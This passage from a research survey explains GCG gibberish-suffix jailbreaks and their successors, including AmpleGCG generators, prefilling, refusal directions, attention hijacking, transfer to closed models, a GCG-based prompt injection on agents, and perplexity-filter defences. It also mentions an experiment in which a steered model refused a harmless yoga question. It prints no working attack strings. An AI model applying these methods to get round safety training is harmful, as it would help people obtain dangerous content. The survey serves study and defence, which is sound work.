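The same sum can include losses from several models, in the hope that a suffix that works on all of them will also work on others. The models must divide text into the same tokens, or their gradients will refer to different vocabularies. Zou and colleagues used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA. These models have different embeddings, but GCG can still combine their gradients because it computes them for whole tokens.

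### What GCG achieved in 2023

To test the method, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a benchmark in two parts. One part contains 500 harmful strings, between 3 and 44 tokens long, which the attacker must make the model reproduce exactly. The other contains about 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. AdvBench became a standard test set, and many later results on suffixes use it.

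They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, giving both the same number of evaluations. The figures are success rates.

| Task | GCG, Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt, Vicuna-7B | GCG, Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| One behaviour, with its own suffix | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix for 25 training behaviours | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
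| The same suffix on 100 new behaviours | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

Searching all positions at once made a large difference on the harder tasks. On Vicuna, which has weak safety training, both methods could make the model comply with almost anything, so they differed only in how often they made it output an exact target string. PEZ and GBDA, two older methods that search through continuous embeddings, produced no exact strings on either model.

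The universal suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84% of behaviours that were not used to find it, while suffixes tailored to individual behaviours worked on only 56%. This may be because a search with only one request can lower the loss in ways that depend on that request's exact target and do not lead to compliance, whereas a suffix that has to work for 25 requests needs a more general effect.

The results on closed models attracted the most attention. Zou and colleagues trained three suffixes on open models and sent them, with 388 new behaviours, to the leading chatbots of the time, including one running PaLM 2, the Google model behind Bard.

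| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, trained on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The ensemble row gives the attacker four tries at each behaviour, one with each of the three suffixes and one with all three joined together, and counts a success if any of them works. The 86.6% success rate for GPT-3.5 combines these tries, and no single prompt reached it. The scoring for PaLM 2 was even more lenient, because Zou and colleagues collected eight replies to every prompt and needed only one to be harmful. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the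 long string and replied with a request for clarification.

Transfer may also have been uneven because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, rather than because some target models were safer. Attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its imitators than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues therefore warned against drawing strong conclusions from the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. They suggested training imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on the originals would then succeed more often.

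Running the search longer did not always help. In a run against all four open models, transfer to closed models improved during the first half, while the loss was falling quickly. In the second half, the loss levelled off and transfer got worse. The suffix was apparently overfitting, meaning that it was adapting to peculiarities of the models it was trained on. An attacker targeting a closed model may therefore do better to stop early, but cannot tell when from the loss alone.

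### Low loss and successful attacks

Loss only partly predicts whether a suffix will work, even on the model used for the search. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) plotted the loss of every suffix that GCG tested for one request to Llama 2. Suffixes with a low loss were more likely to work, but some failed, and many with a higher loss succeeded.

The failures came from adding up the loss over all the tokens in the target opening. A suffix can leave "Sure" unlikely but make nearly all the rest of "Sure, here is the soup recipe" very likely once "Sure" has been written. The total loss is low because only one token is unlikely. But that token comes first when the model writes its own reply, so the model starts with "Sorry" instead, and the rest of the target no longer matters.

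GCG normally returns only the suffix with the lowest loss and discards the others. Liao and Sun kept every candidate and tried them all. On 30 randomly chosen AdvBench requests, the share that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 20% to about 77%, with an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes for each request. This shows that GCG had been discarding suffixes that worked, though the two rates are not directly comparable because the second gives the attacker many more tries.

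Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changed the loss instead. GCG gives every token of the target the same weight, while their version gives more weight to the tokens that the model currently rates least likely. These are mostly words that set the form of an answer, such as "Sure" and "Step", and have little to do with its subject, so a suffix trained on a single request can work on many others. Wang and Qi also added a penalty for the word "I", because nearly all refusals contain it. They reported a success rate of 99.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 66.0% for GCG, and about 80% fewer queries.

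GCG's success rate varies considerably between studies. For suffixes made for individual requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 56%, Liao and Sun 20%, and Wang and Qi 66%. The studies used different requests, settings and ways of judging replies. Liao and Sun, for example, counted a reply as harmful only if both a word list and a classifier agreed. A reported improvement over GCG is therefore most informative when the same researchers ran both methods.

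### Models trained to write suffixes

Liao and Sun used the thousands of working suffixes that GCG had been discarding to train a language model to write new ones. They ran GCG on 445 AdvBench requests and kept the suffixes that their judges counted as successful, which left usable examples for 318 requests. They then trained a version of Llama 2 to read a harmful request and write suffixes for it. Once it is trained, the resulting model, AmpleGCG, needs no search and no gradients from the target, and it produces 200 suffixes for a request in about four seconds.

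Liao and Sun tested AmpleGCG on 100 requests, 56 of which they had picked because none of GCG's candidate suffixes for them had worked on Llama 2. With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG succeeded on 99%. With 1,000, it succeeded on all 56 difficult requests. It had evidently learned something general about which suffixes suit which requests, since it succeeded where GCG, the source of its training data, had failed.

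The number of tries accounts for some of its advantage. A single universal suffix from GCG succeeded on 39% of the same 100 requests, but 257 universal suffixes saved during one GCG run succeeded on 94%. The comparison on closed models, which used 50 requests, shows a similar pattern:

| Method | Tries per request | GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, best suffix | 1 | 12% | 0% |
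| GCG, saved suffixes | 140 | 56% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 92% | 6% |

AmpleGCG still did considerably better on GPT-3.5 than GCG's saved suffixes did with a comparable number of tries. On GPT-4, no method got far.

Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, looked for a better way to train the generator. They first tested how learning ordinary language beforehand affects a model's ability to write gibberish suffixes. After training on the same examples, a model pretrained on ordinary language succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 74% for one that started from scratch. They suggest that pretraining helps the generator recognise kinds of request and match them to kinds of suffix.

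They also used about 100 times as many training examples as the original and a stricter classifier to choose them. The old classifier had often accepted replies that contained neither a refusal nor harmful content. Removing about 1.6 million doubtful examples raised the success rate from 96% to 99%.

In the final comparison, two judges had to agree that a reply was harmful. With 100 tries per request, the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 81% for AmpleGCG to 90% for AmpleGCG-Plus. On GPT-4, with 200 tries, it rose from 6% to 12%, and to 22% when Kumar and colleagues put an agreeing phrase after each suffix. The GPT-4 test had only 50 requests, so these rates represent 3, 6 and 11 successes.

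GCG repeats most of its computation for each search, whereas AmpleGCG does this work once, in training, and can then generate hundreds of different suffixes for any request. A developer who blocks one published suffix, or trains a model to refuse it, has therefore done little to stop the rest. An attacker using a generator still needs many tries, though, and a service that notices a user sending the same request 200 times with different endings can easily recognize an attack.

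## Why can meaningless text undo a refusal?

A gibberish suffix can turn a refusal into an answer even though it gives the model no reason to comply. Much of what researchers know about why this happens comes from studying the internal activity of small open models. In these models, whether a reply will be a refusal depends heavily on the activity at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts writing. A successful suffix dominates that activity and weakens the signal that normally leads to a refusal, so the reply opens with agreement. Safety training mostly affects how replies begin, so it does little to stop the model after that opening.

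This account combines several explanations that were tested in separate experiments. Researchers still disagree about whether the model detects that the request is harmful and whether the suffix has any meaning to the model.

### Safety training mostly affects the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began each of its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore appear safe just by learning to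 open with an apology, because it already learned in pretraining to follow an apology like this with a refusal.

To see whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. The danger is clear if the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is split after its first token, $h_1$:

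$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make the whole product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, the probability that the reply begins with "Sure". The restaurant's chatbot might almost never begin that way, but once a reply does start with "Sure", the chatbot might give the soup recipe as readily as a model that was never trained to refuse.

An attacker who controls the software can write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when given 40 tokens, in 57.0%. GCG has a similar effect through the user's message, by making the model more likely to begin its reply agreeably.

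Training has this effect partly because people who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. When developers instead score the model's own replies, a model that has learned to refuse immediately almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer for them to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this by proving that, under certain conditions, training mainly changes predictions of the early tokens and leaves later predictions close to the base model's.

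Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply starts out harmful and breaks off into a refusal. Success rates fell for both kinds of attack:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The drop in GCG's success rate after the extra training is good evidence that suffixes exploit shallow training. But GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of its targets, even though the same training nearly eliminated prefilling attacks, so a suffix may do more than get the model to start its reply by agreeing.

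More recent models have the same weakness, though some withstand longer prefills. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 prefilled tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Developers can extend the protection further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that, between tokens 20 and 100, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training.

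Zhang and colleagues also found that a model in the middle of a harmful answer still has the information it needs to refuse. When they inserted the template tokens that normally open the model's turn, Claude Sonnet 4 resumed refusing more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier using the internal activity at those tokens could distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. These tokens come just before every reply, so they are a natural place to look for a suffix's effect.

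### Refusal as a direction

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat this list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Just as one number can describe how far north a place is on a map, one number can describe how far a point lies along any direction in this space. Researchers look for directions that track a particular concept or behaviour.

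Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the template tokens after 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that controlled refusals best. To remove it from an activation $\mathbf{x}$, they calculated

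$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is how far the activation lies along it. Without this component, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction had the opposite effect: Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

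Arditi and colleagues then tested an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations lay far along the refusal direction both for the plain instructions and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions. Junk text alone therefore does not have this effect, but the experiment covered only one model and one adversarial suffix.

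Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found similar shifts in a broader study, *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, and used the stories to find a direction for each pair. They ran a faster version of GCG on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The suffixes moved the activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets before the reply began. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher.

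Scherbakov and colleagues next pushed the activations in the opposite direction. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful replies, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random pushes of the same size lowered it to 0.377, so part of the drop came simply from disturbing the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 0.340 to 0.201, while random pushes barely changed it. The directions therefore affect whether the attack works, although much of the harmful behaviour remained in Llama.

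A single refusal direction is probably a simplification. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. However, pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

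A suffix may also suppress refusal without disguising the request's harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with *Representation Engineering* (2023), which found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be true if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept it. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template tokens after the instruction, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

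To test whether a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless instructions with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, so the model complied with a request that it still represented as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions also separate in certain layers of models from five families.

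### How a suffix hijacks attention

The template tokens at the end of the prompt are the same for every request. They carry information about a particular request only because of attention, the part of the model that brings information from earlier tokens into later ones. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight, then combines their information in proportion to the weights. The weights add up to 1, so a head that gives more weight to the suffix gives less to everything else.

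Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads in Qwen that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to that instead. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this effect on a larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions into nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

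In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. The attacks consistently failed when the blocked part was the final template tokens, but only occasionally when it was the agreeable opening of the reply.

To test whether the first cut worked only by stopping the model from saying "Sure", Ben-Tov and colleagues forced replies to begin with "Sure" or with filler. The cut still stopped nearly all the attacks. Even when they prefilled a longer agreeable opening, it stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. The suffix therefore does more than produce an agreeable opening, which may also explain why GCG held up better than prefilling against Qi and colleagues' extra training.

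They also tried the reverse. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same instruction, and copied the output of the attention layers at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although the prompt text had not changed. Also copying the output at the first few reply tokens helped only a little more.

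To measure how strongly a suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. It is the share of the attention output at the last template token that comes from a given part of the prompt. For a part $\mathcal{T}$ in layer $\ell$, a simplified version of their formula is

$$D_{\mathcal{T}}^{(\ell)}=\frac{\left\langle\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbf{y}_i^{(\ell)},\ \mathbf{y}^{(\ell)}\right\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{y}^{(\ell)}\rVert^2}$$

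where $\mathbf{y}_i$ is what token $i$ contributes through all the heads and $\mathbf{y}$ is the total from all tokens. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The scores for all parts of the prompt sum to 1. For example, if the total is (4, 2), and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0), then the suffix scores 14/20, or 0.7, and the request only 0.1.

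GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, averaged over the upper half of the layers. The other kinds included random text, historical facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that tells the model to begin its answer agreeably. The handwritten jailbreak's lower score suggests that readable attacks depend less on this mechanism.

Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation between the two rankings reached 0.55 in layer 20 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match), which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The pattern held even among prompts that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a side effect of success.

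Stronger evidence comes from changing the amount of hijacking. When the researchers rewarded hijacking during the search for suffixes, the average share of instructions that a suffix worked on rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose only from 35% to 39%.

They also tried suppressing it as a defence, by reducing the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. This does not require knowing where a suffix begins. On about 1,500 GCG prompts for each model, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma, 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two percentage points or less. The test used existing prompts, and an attacker who searched for new suffixes with the defence in place might do better.

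Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only GCG suffixes, mostly on Gemma2-2B. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so their results do not show that the same mechanism operates in much larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found weaker refusal signals and less attention to harmful words in reasoning models, but it studied a different attack that uses readable text.

Results from one model may not hold for even a near-identical one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models and compared which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each. The correlation was 0.984 between models built from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, even though they received the same safety training. Most of the jailbreaks were readable text rather than computed suffixes,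 and the study did not examine the models' internal mechanisms. Its results are still a reason to repeat experiments like Arditi and colleagues' suffix test on more than one model.

### Does the gibberish mean anything to the model?

The dominance score measures how much a suffix contributes, but not what it contributes. *Talking Nonsense* looked for structure in the gibberish itself. It used GCG to search for 20-token prompts that would elicit 800 exact texts, with 200 each from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and the harmful strings in AdvBench. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

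| Model | Wikipedia | News | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Harmful texts had the highest success rate on every model. The researchers suggest that safety training may not extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language. The results do show that safety training gave little protection here. However, the harmful texts were also among the most predictable in the test, and predictable texts were generally easier to elicit, so the results don't show that harmfulness made the task easier. The task also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, because the prompt contained no readable harmful request for the model to refuse.

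The gibberish had some structure. Prompts for Wikipedia passages often contained "wiki", although the passages never did, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target text, but prompts with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. The prompts had about the same perplexity as random tokens, meaning that the model assigned them similarly low probabilities. The order of their tokens was slightly more regular than chance, but much less regular than in ordinary language.

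The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful ones, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. A person can usually understand a sentence with a word missing, so if these prompts have a meaning, they do not convey it the way ordinary sentences do.

Some suffixes seem to act as formatting instructions. Wang and Qi found that a single suffix could give the answers to different requests the same layout. One suffix containing fragments of mathematical typesetting made the model present its answers as a theorem followed by numbered steps.

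Gibberish can carry much more detailed information when researchers search for strings that preserve meaning. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for unreadable versions of ordinary sentences that models could translate back. They then asked questions about sentences describing invented things, so that a model could not answer from memory. GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, answered 88% correctly from the gibberish, compared with 98% from the original sentences and 61% from shuffled words mixed with symbols. The models appeared to ignore the noise and work out the meaning from the relevant words that remained. But Duan and colleagues selected their strings for meaning, which GCG does not do, so their results do not show that a jailbreak suffix contains a hidden message.

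## Do gibberish suffixes still work on current models?

Gibberish suffixes still work on many small open models when the attacker runs the search on the model itself, but they transfer poorly to newer closed models. In 2023, four tries with suffixes made on open models got GPT-4 to answer almost half of Zou and colleagues' requests. In 2026, Luo and Han tried GCG strings made on other models, with up to 15 tries per request. GPT-4o answered 15% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 2%. Outsiders cannot run GCG on a closed model, so low transfer rates show only that a working suffix is hard to find from outside, not that none exists.

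### Direct attacks on open models

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three open models, using AdvBench and a set of requests for harmful code. They had GPT-4o judge the replies.

| Model | Parameters | AdvBench | Coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
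| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, probably because their loss has a more complicated shape and the search gets stuck, but their results do not establish this. Different companies trained the three models in different ways, and GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers. The search was also small, testing 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, less than a tenth of the evaluations in the original GCG attack. A short search probably does worst on models where working suffixes are rare.

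Tan and colleagues suggest that attacks succeeded more often on coding requests because a reasoning model judges for itself whether a request is harmful, which is harder to do with code. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between coding and other requests was widest for the small Llama model, which does not reason this way. Safety training that covers harmful code less thoroughly would explain the gap at least as well.

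Attack success rates can differ greatly between models of similar size. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran GCG at its original size, and it succeeded on 77% of AdvBench requests to Mistral-7B but only 5% to Llama-3-8B. They attribute Llama's low rate to Meta's safety training. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) attacked five models with about 7 billion parameters each, and success ranged from 11% to 94%.

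*GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), which used a genetic algorithm instead of GCG, found a similar contrast between two models with 3 billion parameters. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 13% to 18% on Llama-3.2-3B. However, the suffixes contributed little to the Qwen result, because that model already answered most of the requests without one, and adding a short suffix often made it slightly less likely to comply.

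Results for a single model can also vary widely between studies. GCG succeeded against Vicuna-7B 91% of the time in Eddoubi and colleagues' study and 5% of the time in Wertheizer and colleagues' study. When Wertheizer and colleagues ran a second test with a different implementation of GCG, their defence lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna by 32 percentage points, so the rate without the defence must have been at least 32%. Mistral did badly in both studies, so it is a more reliable example of a vulnerable model.

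### Strings placed before the request

GCG normally puts its string after the request, but the algorithm doesn't require this. Eddoubi and colleagues also computed strings to go before the request. They used 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | String after the request | String before the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 11% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 60% |
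| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 71% |

Neither position was better overall. With 100 requests, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the ones for Qwen and Mistral are probably real. A test that uses only suffixes would therefore make Qwen look more robust than it is.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string in both positions and counted a success if either worked. This raised the rate for Vicuna's front-placed strings from 83% to 99%. Some of that gain comes from having a second try.

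Strings placed before the request also complicate the explanation that suffixes work by hijacking attention. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the target opening and found that successful suffixes received a lot of it in the later layers. When successful strings came before the request, most layers attended mainly to the request itself. This is compatible with the finding by Ben-Tov and colleagues that the critical attention came from the template tokens before the reply, but their account may apply only to suffixes.

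### Transfer to other models

An attacker who has a model's weights does not need a suffix. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that the attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. In practice, gibberish suffixes are therefore most dangerous if they transfer to models whose weights are secret.

Even between open models, transfer depends heavily on the target. Wertheizer and colleagues took about 2,000 suffixes made on 20 open models and tried them on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The suffixes succeeded 36.6% of the time on Mistral and 2.5% on Llama-3, including those made on the target model itself. Suffixes made on Llama-3 worked on 31% of requests to Mistral but only 5% of requests to Llama-3.

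In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, strings made on other models succeeded at most 5% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 1% on Llama 2, even with a try in each position. They succeeded 52% to 73% of the time on Vicuna, but Vicuna is a poor test of transfer because its safety training is weak. Luo and Han got it to answer 58% of their harmful requests within five tries without using any attack.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison across model families. It measured prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. While an AI agent carried out a user's task in a simulated workplace, it came across planted text, for example in a calendar entry, telling it to do something else. The planted instruction had 15 tokens of gibberish on each side, computed with GCG. An attack succeeded if the agent carried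 out the instruction, such as sending an email.

Hofer and colleagues computed the strings on Qwen3-4B and sent them unchanged to seven other models. They made some strings for one task and others for a range of tasks.

| Model | Made for one task | Made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
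| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks still worked 22% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family but mostly failed outside it. Within the family, increasing size beyond 32 billion parameters gave little extra protection, and the much larger Qwen3-235B was almost as vulnerable. The test favoured the attacker because Hofer and colleagues selected cases in which the injection had already worked on Qwen3-4B.

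These rates may not carry over to jailbreaks, where the model has to recognise a harmful request. Many of the planted instructions were harmless in themselves, so the agent had to recognise that they did not come from the user.

Luo and Han tested jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests, using suffixes from GCG and from AmpleGCG, a model trained to write them. They tried each request up to 15 times with each method and up to 15 times without a suffix.

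| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| GCG | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 98% | 16% | 5% |

The strings still helped a little on GPT-4o, but on Claude Sonnet 4 they did no better than asking plainly. Adaptive, another method in the same group, reached a 44% success rate on Claude. It combines a computed suffix with a long readable template, so that result is weak evidence about gibberish alone. Luo and Han also ran pilot tests on the strongest closed models, where attacks of all kinds almost never succeeded. They attribute this to the providers' extensive safeguards, so the models themselves could be more vulnerable than the results suggest.

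*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) reports better transfer to older models. GCG strings made on Llama 2 succeeded 17% of the time on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5. But elsewhere the paper gives GCG a 0.5% success rate on GPT-3.5, so its numbers are weak evidence.

Researchers can only partly explain why suffixes transfer better within a model family. Wertheizer and colleagues compared how pairs of models represent harmful requests internally. Within a family, suffixes transferred better between models with more similar representations (rank correlation 0.91). Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so this similarity cannot explain transfer in general.

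### Perplexity filters

A service can also try to block gibberish before it reaches the model. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable the message is. For a text of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n})=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a customer's question has four tokens, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The customer then adds four tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1/10,000. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole message has a perplexity of only 200 because the ordinary words bring down the average. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would let the message through if it scored the whole text, but would catch the gibberish if it scored four tokens at a time.

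Jain and colleagues tested both versions on GCG prompts for five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, and used ten-token windows for the second version. Almost no GCG prompts got past either filter. But the whole-message filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. They considered these rates far too high for rejecting messages outright, and suggested using the filters to trigger further checks instead.

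False alarms are common because ordinary messages can be improbable too. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a perplexity of about 137 for "This film is good", measured with the small language model GPT-2. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises the perplexity to about 1,045, enough to trigger a filter with a threshold of 1,000.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to score high. Languages that the scoring model rarely saw in training are likely to cause similar problems, though the evidence is indirect. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, found that GPT-2's probability estimates are less stable outside English.

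A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the filter's threshold. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) sets a threshold that 99.9% of natural text passes, based on ten million short windows of that text. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a filter on emails containing prompt injections. It caught between 68% and 90% of the unreadable attacks while flagging at most 1% of harmless emails. A filter that handles programmers' questions would probably raise more false alarms at the same threshold.

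Luo and Han tested a perplexity filter against five kinds of single-prompt attack, several of which use readable text that such a filter is not designed to catch. The filter lowered success rates by an average of 19.2% and made the protected models 8.9% less useful on ordinary requests. PromptGuard, a small classifier trained to detect attacks, lowered success rates by 54.0% and usefulness by 0.8%.

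### Readable suffixes

An attacker can respond to a perplexity filter by searching for a suffix that looks like ordinary language. The search then has two objectives: to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and to keep the suffix itself probable as text. Jain and colleagues wrote the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

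where $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. GCG could not satisfy both objectives. As Jain and colleagues gave more weight to fluency, the attack soon did worse than the plain request. At the highest weight that left the attack any use, only about 20% of the prompts got past the windowed filter. They warned that this might reflect the weakness of the search methods then available.

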